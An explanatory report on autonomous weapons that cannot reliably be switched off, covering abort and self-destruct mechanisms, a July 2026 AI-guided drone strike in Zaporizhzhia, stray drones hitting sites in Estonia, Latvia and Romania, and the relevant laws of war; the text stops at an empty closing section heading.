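# Autonomous weapons that cannot be reliably switched off: injury, infrastructure damage, pollution and the rules proposed

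## What these weapons are and how one is switched off

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without a person carrying out those steps. Some are older than computers, such as sea mines that explode when a ship's hull touches them. More recently, manufacturers have made flying munitions that work this way, some of them small and cheap enough for an army to release in large numbers. The people who release them may have no reliable way to stop them afterwards, and some of those that miss stay live on the ground. They can harm bystanders, infrastructure and the land where the wreckage comes down. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the argument is about the off-switch, meaning any way of stopping a released weapon or making it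 safe, whether someone operates it from a distance or the maker builds it in.

### What counts as one of these weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as weapons that a person activates but whose sensors then trigger the attack. The sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. These weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The definition includes mines and certain armed drones but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves, such as a drone that flies unaided to coordinates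 someone entered beforehand, though that drone may be just as hard to call back.

Official definitions mostly depend on what a weapon *can* do. This is true of the wording that governments settled on in Geneva in 2026, which the chair explains in a United Nations transcript is about capability, whatever the designers intended. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that such definitions leave a gap, because a weapon that has broken down cannot, strictly, select and attack anything, so a rule built on "can" might not cover it. The paper would add the words "if properly functioning". This matters for off-switches because a weapon that nobody can stop may well have something broken in it.

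A loitering munition is an armed drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting its target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired between them. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as controlled by an operator, who watches through a two-way datalink, authorises the strike and can still call it off if conditions change. By that description, they are not autonomous weapons. The usual example of an autonomous one is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries designed for use against air defences, although it remains unclear whether anyone has ever used it in an autonomous mode. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* reported in April 2024 that some weapons let the user switch between assisted and fully autonomous operation, which makes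 it easy to turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one.

A submunition is one of several smaller explosive munitions that a bomb, shell or rocket releases. Most simply fall and should explode on landing, but a target-seeking submunition also has sensors. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions describes this type as "designed to detect and engage a single target object", wording that British law repeats in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). The ICRC cites legal commentators who take "object" to mean vehicles and equipment, not people. If the sensors find no such object, the submunition still comes down with its explosive inside.

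### Small, cheap and many

Until now, autonomous weapons have mostly operated in circumstances that made them fairly easy to supervise. According to the ICRC, many are fixed in one place, most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost all have an operator who watches them in real time and can step in. The typical example is a warship gun that shoots down missiles.

Scientific American reported that a small loitering munition costs about $50,000. It may be no bigger than a model aircraft, yet it can deliver several kilograms of explosive to a target 50 kilometres away. Fifty of them released together from a single point could be anywhere within some 7,850 square kilometres, an area about three times the size of Luxembourg.

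Small munitions have little room for a spare battery or a second safety circuit, which compete for weight with fuel and explosive. They are also easy to overlook in long grass and easy for a child to pick up. Their low price discourages backups too, because a part that would add almost nothing to the cost of a large missile adds noticeably to theirs. But the quantity used probably matters most. No operator can follow fifty video feeds at once, and a failure rate that seems low for one munition can still leave many live ones on the ground when thousands are used.

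### Stopping a weapon in flight

The most familiar off-switch is a radio signal. Remote deactivation needs a transmitter within range, a receiver on the munition, a channel clear enough to carry the message, and an operator who sees in time that something has gone wrong. It fails if any of these is missing. The makers may have left out the receiver, a hill may block the signal, or the other side may be jamming (drowning out a radio or satellite-navigation signal).

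According to observers cited in Scientific American, the most significant advantage of autonomous munitions over remote-controlled ones is that they still work when the enemy jams communications. Some armies do without the radio link altogether for the same reason. But jamming can also block an abort signal, so the signal is least likely to arrive when a commander most wants autonomy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns against these weapons, proposes to reverse the default. The on-board computer would have no connection to the firing circuit, so only a remote operator could fire. If the signal were lost, the munition would not explode, though it would still land somewhere. Jamming would therefore defeat the weapon, which is what buyers are paying to avoid, so they have little reason to adopt the design voluntarily.

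A timer needs no outside signal. It needs a clock, a power supply and an instruction to carry out when time runs out, such as to stop searching, come down or explode. A damaged circuit or a flat battery can stop the clock. Even a timer that works perfectly can fail to prevent harm, because it measures only elapsed time. If a bus drives into the search area in the third minute of a thirty-minute setting, the munition keeps searching for the other twenty-seven.

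A limit on area works only if the munition can determine its position, usually from navigation satellites. If the signal is jammed, the munition has to estimate its position from speed and heading, and the error grows as it flies. Spoofing, which replaces the true signal with a false one, is worse because the munition can cross the boundary while its own readings still place it inside. The boundary also has to be drawn sensibly. The ICRC warns that the larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely events on the ground will invalidate the judgement a commander made at launch.

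The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to break off its attack or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot finish within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. A weapon without a communications link, such as a munition with no radio, can only break off, and it relies entirely on its clock and position fix to do so.

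Designers can also program a munition to respond when it loses the operator's signal by circling, flying home, coming down or blowing itself up. This needs a receiver, some way to tell a real loss from a brief dropout, and, for flying home, working navigation. The response never starts in a munition that never had a link. Jamming may block the satellite signal along with the radio, and then a munition programmed to return cannot find its way. The programmed response can also be dangerous. A munition can be set to continue its attack when the link is lost, and one that flies home with a live warhead endangers anyone at the landing site.

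It is hard to say how often any of these measures fails in combat. Militaries do not release data on how well AI weapons perform, according to Scientific American, and Bode and Watts faced the same lack of data when they tried to establish how much control operators actually have.

### Making a missed one safe

Other mechanisms deal with munitions that should have exploded but did not. Their names are similar enough to confuse, and the 1996 mines treaty, *Amended Protocol II* to the CCW, defines them one after another.

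A self-destruction mechanism blows up the munition automatically after a set time or event. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, it must be additional to the main trigger, so that it can still detonate a dud (a munition that was armed and should have exploded but did not). An electronic mechanism needs power and an intact circuit, and a hard landing that damaged the main trigger may have disabled it too. When it does work, it still causes an explosion, at a time that nobody on the spot has chosen.

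Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable without blowing it up. This spares anyone nearby the blast but leaves the explosive in place. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2019) describes a self-neutralised mine as "inoperative, but not necessarily safe to handle", and says the process may be reversible in landmines. The mechanism can fail through damage or loss of power, and the failure may not show from the outside, so a clearance worker has to treat every such munition as live.

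Self-deactivation is the simplest of these mechanisms and perhaps the most dependable. The munition becomes inoperable when an essential part, usually a battery, runs out permanently, as all batteries eventually do. This doesn't work if the munition can fire without the battery. Even when the munition needs the battery to fire, its explosive remains live after the battery dies, and a fire or a hard enough blow might still set it off. Electronic self-destruction mechanisms often rely on a battery too, and if that battery dies early, the munition can't destroy itself.

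### Two jobs, three hazards

Stopping a weapon that is still seeking a target is a separate task from making a weapon safe after it has missed. If an operator calls off a strike at the last moment, the munition stops seeking but is still in the air, with a few kilograms of explosive on board and no target.

The Department of Defense's directive covers guided munitions that select their own targets but excludes mines and unexploded explosive ordnance. On a plain reading, it stops applying to a guided munition once the munition has landed without exploding.

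The ICRC's proposed rules cover both stopping an autonomous weapon and making its explosive safe, but their wording lets the first substitute for the second. The ICRC wants users to be able to deactivate the weapon in good time. It calls for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup, only where users cannot do this. A munition with a good radio link would seem to comply even if its explosive stayed live after it landed. The backup leaves a similar gap, because its purpose is that the weapon should "no longer function as an AWS" (an autonomous weapon system), and a munition with a dead sensor and a live charge meets that requirement. The ICRC could fairly answer that its rules are meant to add to existing treaties, including a CCW protocol that obliges the parties to a conflict to clear what they leave behind. But clearance comes after the fighting, sometimes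 long after, while a mechanism inside the munition can act within hours.

The hazard changes over time. In flight, the weapon moves around for minutes or hours and may attack the wrong person or thing. A radio signal, a timer, an area limit or a lost-link response can help at this stage.

An armed munition on the ground can stay dangerous for years. The UNMAS glossary defines a munition as armed when every element of its firing chain is in line and ready to go off if something supplies the energy. A plough hitting the munition or a person picking it up might do so. Munitions left in this state are among the explosive remnants of war, which are the unexploded or abandoned munitions left after fighting. The radio and the area limit don't work on them, so only a mechanism inside the munition or a clearance team can make them safe.

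Debris is what remains after the explosive has gone: casing, wire, batteries and unburnt fuel. It can injure people as it falls, and Lundgren and Wood mention that when a defensive weapon hits a target, the wreckage can land on inhabited areas. An off-switch cannot remove debris, and self-destruction creates more of it. The extra debris is usually worth accepting to get rid of an armed munition in a field, but less so over a town.

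### How many stay live

The armed munitions on the ground are the easiest part of this to put into numbers. The sum is:

*expected live remnants = number released × share that neither explode nor are destroyed × share of those whose off-switch fails*

The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose an army releases 10,000 munitions and 30% are left over. Some of these are duds, some never found a target, and jamming or gunfire brought down others with the warhead intact. That makes 3,000. If the off-switch fails in 1% of them, 30 live munitions remain. At a failure rate of 10% there are 300, and at 0.1% there are 3. The share left over matters just as much as the quality of the switch:

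| Share left over (of 10,000 released) | Switch fails in 10% | Switch fails in 1% | Switch fails in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 5 |

The 1996 treaty sets failure limits of this sort for some mines. Even a strict limit does not guarantee that every munition will be switched off. If 3,000 munitions are left over and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, the probability that at least one stays live is about 95%. For an even chance that none stay live, the failure rate would have to drop to roughly 1 in 4,300.

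The kind of switch also affects the work of the people who have to find those three live munitions. Self-destruction blows up the other 2,997, while self-neutralisation leaves them in place, where they may look exactly like the three live ones. Clearing them then costs close to what it would have with no switch.

The last factor in the calculation is also the easiest to get wrong. It has to be the failure rate among left-over munitions, which are battered because they have hit the ground or something has hit them. Suppose a manufacturer tests undamaged munitions and finds that the switch fails in 1%, but the landing has wrecked the switch completely in one left-over munition out of ten. The true failure rate among the 3,000 is then 10.9%, and the army has left behind about 327 live munitions instead of the 30 expected from the test.

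## A drone with no radio link: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. The Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft that carries an explosive charge into its target, and a pilot normally steers it by radio. Ukrainian investigators say this one had no radio and that software on board picked the target. If they are right, nobody could have called off the attack after launch.

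### The strike

The New York Times published the fullest investigation in late August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, describes how investigators think the drone worked. Operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, the software took over the aiming and searched for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

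The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, gave a slightly different official account the same day, reporting two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. In Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, Fedorov also places the impact on the station's grounds, where it damaged cars. The location matters because it determines whether the drone did roughly what its operators intended by hitting the station, or missed and hit a block of flats. The later account draws on an examination of the wreckage, so it is probably more accurate.

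### What the evidence supports

Almost everything known about the inside of the drone comes from Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage. They reported that the recovered drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the drone that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars for uses such as robotics. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the specialists could read them. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code showing which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

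Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, The Insider reported. The company denied selling the part in Russia but conceded that resellers offer it widely. So Russia does put capable computers into these drones, but the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' word for what the software does. Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

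The drone's radio silence means that no pilot was watching live video over a radio link, because the drone would have had to transmit the video. Without an antenna, it could not receive radio commands either. A fibre-optic cable to the operator would explain both findings, but a pilot using a cable has little need of stored terrain images. Neither finding shows that the drone selected its own target. A drone flying to a fixed point would be just as silent, and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon would exclude it because it only navigates by itself.

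The case for calling this an autonomous weapon therefore rests mainly on the code. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government and writes under the name "Flash", has urged caution about this kind of evidence. Discussing a different Russian drone, he distinguished between recognising a target, selecting one automatically and steering to it automatically, Pryamyi reported. A list of object types is good evidence that a drone can recognise targets, but weaker evidence that it selects them automatically. The flight itself adds little, because hitting a wall on the way does not show what the drone was aiming at.

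The claim that nobody could recall the drone is fairly well supported. That its software chose the propane tanks is a plausible inference. Whether a person or the software chose the target hardly matters for the off-switch, because a drone without an antenna cannot be recalled in either case.

The Zaporizhzhia deaths may well not be the first of their kind, only the first with names and a date attached. Press reports called them the first, but Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the strike more narrowly as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and was continuing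 to develop it "despite resulting civilian casualties". Ukrainian specialists had taken apart intercepted V2Us and found that they, too, had a capable computer and none of the parts an operator would need to control them.

The Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented than the Libyan case people used to cite. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters the year before, using remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel described these weapons as able to attack without a data connection to the operator. It did not make clear whether a Kargu-2 had actually attacked or killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer, STM, maintained that the drone cannot attack until an operator gives the command. The panel published no code and named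 no victims. Its report is therefore evidence of what the panel thought the weapon could do, which is weaker evidence than a module with target categories stored on it.

### Why the link went

Jamming is the main reason to build a drone with no radio link. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains that a standard Molniya has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres and needs a pilot and a radio link. Defenders can therefore jam the link or detect the drone by its transmissions. Ukraine came to depend on jammers because they are cheap compared with missiles.

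Engineers removed the pilot in stages. Russia first fitted Molniyas with cameras and software that lock onto a target and follow it automatically, Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. The operator still chose the target, but the drone could finish the attack if it lost the signal near the end. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with such software still needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. A year later, the AI version of the Molniya needed neither an operator nor communication. Its camera and computer handle navigation, search and the final attack. Because it steers by what the camera sees, it can also fly without satellite navigation, which both sides interfere with.

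With each step, the operator's last chance to call off the attack came earlier. A pilot who steers by radio can turn the drone away until the final second, as long as the link holds. With automatic lock-on, that chance ends when the signal drops, most likely close to the target, where the defenders put their jammers. A drone with no antenna cannot be called off after launch. This option could be lost without anyone deciding it was unimportant, because the abort signal travelled over the same link as everything else, and that link had become a weakness.

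An army could in principle keep a receiver just for the abort signal. The receiver need not transmit, so it would not reveal the drone to a detector. But without video from the drone, the operator would rarely learn of a reason to abort. Jamming near the target would block the signal, and the enemy might try to forge it. Every extra part also matters on a plywood aircraft. A receiver would still work before the drone reached the jammers, and it would help if headquarters learned of a reason to abort after launch.

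### How common these drones are

On 3 July, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun to deploy the autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Euromaidan Press reported up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, so the autonomous ones there can hardly have exceeded a few hundred a month at that time. Ukrainian officials date the first tests in the area to May.

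In a September interview quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov said that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline", while Ukraine, which had started earlier, still had only prototypes. He expects Russia to do the same with the Shahed, the long-range drone it uses against Ukrainian cities. Beskrestnov has an interest in pushing his government to move faster, and nobody has published a count of these drones. But the V2U examination and the Molniya modules both support his account, and the computer costs only a few hundred dollars, so price is not much of an obstacle to wider use.

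Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing a New Scientist article, reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed an earlier test near Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If the report is accurate, that test came about two years before the Zaporizhzhia case, though the dead were soldiers and the test was a one-off.

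Most of the drones Ukraine uses in large numbers are less autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI typically took over particular functions, such as the last part of the flight, rather than the whole process. One recent example is the Hornet, a polystyrene drone that costs about $6,000 and flies more than 100 kilometres. It is only partly piloted by AI, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). However, the hardware is arriving in bulk. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded a $50 million contract for 33,000 "AI strike kits" for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each, DroneXL (2025) reported. Once a drone carries a camera and a capable computer, going from assisted to autonomous attack may require little more than new software.

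A test of target selection in Sweden in January 2026 took place in very different surroundings, over a snow-covered range. A small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, using software from Scaleout Systems, spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never had to step in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article. In that article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) stressed that the drone had relied on a map drawn by a person.

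The map confined the drone during the test, but a boundary protects people only if someone has made sure they are outside it, which is easy on a test range. The operators who attacked Zaporizhzhia had also confined their drone, in effect, by sending it to one petrol station, but making sure nobody is at a city petrol station in the afternoon is close to impossible. The test's other safeguard, a standby pilot, was optional because the software could detect, rank and target objects without a data link. A buyer worried about jamming could use the same system without the pilot.

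### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds both Russia and Ukraine, covers attacks already under way. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The provision does not specify who must act, but lawyers generally read it as covering those who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it.

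The words "becomes apparent" are difficult to apply to a drone without a link. Once it is in the air, its operators learn nothing new through it, so on a narrow reading the duty never arises and they have not breached it. This result is uncomfortable because it would reward an army for using weapons it cannot monitor. A broader reading considers the whole article, which also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. On this reading, an army must justify choosing a drone that nobody can recall, and the argument that the enemy would have jammed the alternative may or may not be enough.

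Defenders of such weapons fairly point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and no one supposes that Article 57 outlaws artillery, but the comparison weakens as the flight gets longer and the software has more choice of targets. The main difference is time. A shell lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's last look at the target is still nearly current. A drone that covers 40 kilometres at, say, 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for 24 minutes, long enough for a bus to arrive or a family to stop for fuel. The drone may also choose a target the operator never saw, whereas a shell goes where the gunner aimed it.

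How much an off-switch would help depends on what has changed since launch.

If an army sends a drone against a fuel lorry on an empty military road and a cyclist comes round the corner, a pilot with a video link might see the cyclist and turn the drone away. The law would not always require this, because harm to one person is not automatically excessive. Without the link, the drone carries on unless its software can recognise people and has instructions to avoid them. Published descriptions of the Molniya code mention only things to attack. At a petrol station in a city, people arrive all day, so the attacker can foresee their presence and has to take it into account before launch, and the duty to cancel an attack adds little.

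Article 41 of the same treaty forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to remotely piloted Ukrainian drones by gesturing at the camera, which worked because a person was watching. A drone that hunts vehicles may do less harm, since the crew can climb out and walk away. But a soldier has no way to surrender to a drone with orders like those in the Bakhmut test, to destroy everything it encounters. An abort receiver would not solve this either, because the operator would have to see the gesture before calling off the attack. That requires a full link that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone.

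A ceasefire that begins after launch is an easier case. Article 57 does not mention ceasefires, and an enemy tank remains a military target after the two sides agree to stop shooting, so the obligation to hold fire comes from the agreement itself. The operators hear of the ceasefire by telephone and do not need to see anything. A simple receiver on the drone would be enough to call it off, provided that the signal got through. The agreement could also set the ceasefire to start an hour after the last permitted launch, by which time every drone with a flight time of 24 minutes would have come down. This costs nothing and needs no agreement about technology, but it works only for weapons with a short and known life, and it does not deal with those that have landed without exploding.

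Governments in the Geneva talks are considering whether to require a way to deactivate these weapons. A rule that a drone could meet with only a radio receiver would help in a ceasefire but would do very little to protect the cyclist or the surrendering soldier.

### Would an off-switch have saved anyone?

An off-switch would probably not have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike if the people who launched the drone had controlled it, because they sent it to a petrol station on purpose. Even with a perfect video link, an operator could have seen the customers and continued the attack. Gwara Media reported that Russian forces had used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026), a chronicle of the week of the strike, lists petrol stations among the places that Russian forces deliberately attacked.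 Unless the station was supplying Ukrainian forces in some way that nobody has described, it was a civilian object and the attack was already unlawful when the drone was launched.

A pilot, however, would probably have seen the apartment building. The drone may have hit that wall because it had no pilot, and with one, the three people below might have lived. Others might have died instead, since a direct hit on propane tanks at a busy station could easily have killed more people.

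The built-in measures would not have helped much either. A timer would not have triggered, because the drone was not lost or overdue. An area limit would have had to be implausibly tight, because the drone was close to where its operators had sent it. Self-destruction would not have helped because the drone exploded anyway. The exception is Stuart Russell's proposal, under which the charge cannot fire without a remote operator's command. With no link, the drone would not have exploded, and the people by the wall would have faced a falling aircraft instead of a blast. But that design requires a remote link, which Russia had removed.

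The off-switch most likely to have saved someone in Zaporizhzhia was a Ukrainian jammer, which could stop a Russian drone. Detectors that picked up the drone's transmissions also gave residents time to take cover. Neither works against a drone with no radio link. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov warned in his post of 3 July. This puts anyone who wants these weapons to have dependable links in a strange position, because the link that lets an attacker call off a strike also lets the defender stop the drone without relying on the attacker's restraint.

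The remaining defence is to shoot the drones down. Euromaidan Press reported the first confirmed interception of an AI Molniya on 9 July, by small Ukrainian interceptor drones. Interceptors of the same types had accounted for 43% of all the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March. An interception can leave a damaged drone with a live charge in the city, and some AI Molniyas fail to explode even when nobody hits them. Beskrestnov noted that the intercepted one carried a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover. The circuit is there to stop Ukrainian specialists from examining the drone, but it would also go off if a passer-by opened the cover.

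## Strike drones that strayed into countries not at war

Unlike the Zaporizhzhia drone, which exploded close to where its operators had sent it, other drones have come down in countries that are not at war. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the start of 2025 to May 2026, and its tally is probably too low. Chomsky's *Russian drone hits Romanian apartment block during overnight attack on Ukraine* reports that Romania's defence ministry had counted 28 breaches of the country's airspace by Russian drones as of late May. Most of the drones did little or no harm, but in the spring of 2026 strays hit a power station, an oil depot and a block of flats.

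### A chimney, an oil depot and a block of flats

At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a drone flew into the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, about two kilometres from the Russian border, and exploded. The explosion damaged the chimney but injured nobody and did not interrupt the electricity supply. Ukraine attacked targets in Russia in three waves that night, and several other drones also crossed into Estonia, InternetUA reported. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, took it to be a Ukrainian drone that Russian electronic warfare had pushed off course, possibly on its way to the Russian port of Ust-Luga.

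Estonian prosecutors checked that explanation with Ukrainian experts but could not confirm it. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reported that the prosecutors closed the case in October because the explosion had left too little of the drone to show where it came from. They found no grounds to think anyone had aimed it at Estonia. A stray Ukrainian drone is still the most likely explanation, given what else was in the air, but it is not an official finding.

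On 7 May, three drones flew into Latvia from Russia, and one flew out again. Police concluded that the other two had hit the same oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, although early accounts had one falling in a field (Dovhaniuk, *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*). Four empty storage tanks were damaged, and crews quickly extinguished a fire, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Ukraine later acknowledged that the drones were its own and blamed Russian interference. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian-type strike drone crashes in Latvia* noted that the outcome could have been entirely different if the tanks had been full.

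At about 2 a.m. on 29 May, a Russian drone struck the roof of a ten-storey apartment building in Galați, a Romanian city near the Ukrainian border, and set a flat on fire. Two people suffered light injuries and about 70 had to leave, the German broadcaster DW reported. Investigators found a partly legible inscription on the wreckage and identified the drone as a Geran-2, a Russian-made single-use attack drone (Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* (2026)). Russia was attacking Ukrainian targets near the Danube that night, but it is less clear why this drone crossed the border. Ukrainian jamming, a fault or a carelessly planned route could have caused it.

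### Strays and disputed cases

A drone has strayed only if the side that launched it did not intend it to go where it went. By that definition, the most serious drone damage to a nuclear site so far may not have been caused by a stray. On 14 February 2025, a drone with an explosive warhead hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chornobyl, in northern Ukraine. It tore a hole in the roof and started fires in the insulation that took about three weeks to put out. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, but in December 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the shelter had lost its primary safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Ukraine accused Russia of a deliberate strike, and Russia denied responsibility. If Ukraine is right, a better off-switch would not have prevented the damage, because Russia would have had no reason to use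 it.

Intent is also disputed in the Polish case. On the night of 9 September 2025, two or three dozen unarmed Russian drones entered Poland over about seven hours. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not targeted Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones astray. The number of drones makes an accident harder to believe, though one jammer can divert a whole group. Allied forces shot down up to four of the drones. The only house seriously damaged was reportedly hit by a missile that a Polish fighter jet had fired at a drone.

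### How a drone loses its way

Most long-range strike drones fly to coordinates entered before launch. An onboard receiver calculates the drone's position from the travel times of signals from several satellites, and the autopilot steers to keep the drone on its planned route. The signals are very weak by the time they arrive, so a transmitter near the route can overpower them.

When jamming forces the drone to estimate its position, small measurement errors add up. A drone whose heading is off by three degrees will be about 5 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres and about 21 after 400. Errors in measured acceleration can be worse, because at first the resulting position error roughly quadruples when the time without satellite signals doubles. Advance's *The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang* noted that an error of several kilometres can be enough to carry a drone over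 a border.

Spoofing can divert a drone before errors build up. If a false signal places a drone that is on its route ten kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot steers west until the readings look right, which leaves the drone ten kilometres west of its route. Experts cited in Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* said the false signal shifts the course gradually, so the autopilot has no sudden jump to react to.

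Either method could explain the Auvere incident, because Auvere is so close to the border. Drift is a weaker explanation for Rēzekne. With the same three-degree error, even a drone that set out along the border would have to fly about 760 kilometres to reach a point 40 kilometres inside Latvia. Larger errors are possible, but a false position seems more likely. The Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* describes the Rēzekne drones as spoofed, presumably by Russian forces.

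Nobody could call these drones back without a working link. A drone may not have one at such ranges, and jamming can block it, as it did with the piloted Molniyas. Even with a good link, a spoofed drone would report a false position, so its operator would see it on course and have no reason to intervene.

Ukraine maintains that Russia diverts its drones towards the Baltic states on purpose. Keir Giles, an analyst at the London institute Chatham House, said that Russia had no reason to stop, since the diversions have a large effect and no downside for it (BB.lv's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026)). That is a motive, but it doesn't prove intent, because Russia would jam and spoof signals around its oil ports in any case, and some of the drones thrown off course would end up across a nearby border.

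### Whether the Rēzekne drones chose the tanks

Two drones that strayed independently would be unlikely to hit the same oil depot. In May, Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, offered one possible explanation for why two did. He said long-range drones have some AI and can search for the kinds of target they are programmed to find, so these may have mistaken the Latvian oil tanks for Russian ones (European Pravda, *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit*, 2026).

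Asked whether the stray drones had been autonomous and picked the wrong targets, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, said that the two examined were not of that type and that the details were classified (Schifrin and Kopelev, in *NATO’s Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). Her answer deserves more weight than the claim it contradicts because it rests on an examination, though outsiders can't check it. Spoofing could also explain why both drones hit the same place, since two drones with the same destination and the same false offset would come down at the same wrong point. But that point would be an oil depot only through bad luck or very precise Russian steering, so target-seeking software better explains why the drones hit one.

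A stray drone that flies to coordinates hits whatever is where it comes down, which in eastern Latvia is usually forest, farmland or water. On 23 May one exploded in Lake Drīdzis and hurt no one. A target-seeking drone that strayed would look for something resembling its target, so a navigation error could lead it to attack the wrong country's oil tanks. It would be more likely to hit a tank than a drone that came down at random, because its camera can search far more ground than the tanks cover.

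The same equipment could also keep drones from straying. BB.lv's experts listed AI navigation among Ukraine's possible remedies, because a drone that navigates without satellites is much less vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. Estonia and Latvia would benefit if Ukrainian drones navigated by camera, as the AI Molniya reportedly does, but the same hardware could also search for targets. A sensible limit would be to allow the search only after the camera has confirmed that the drone is over the intended area.

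### What could have stopped them

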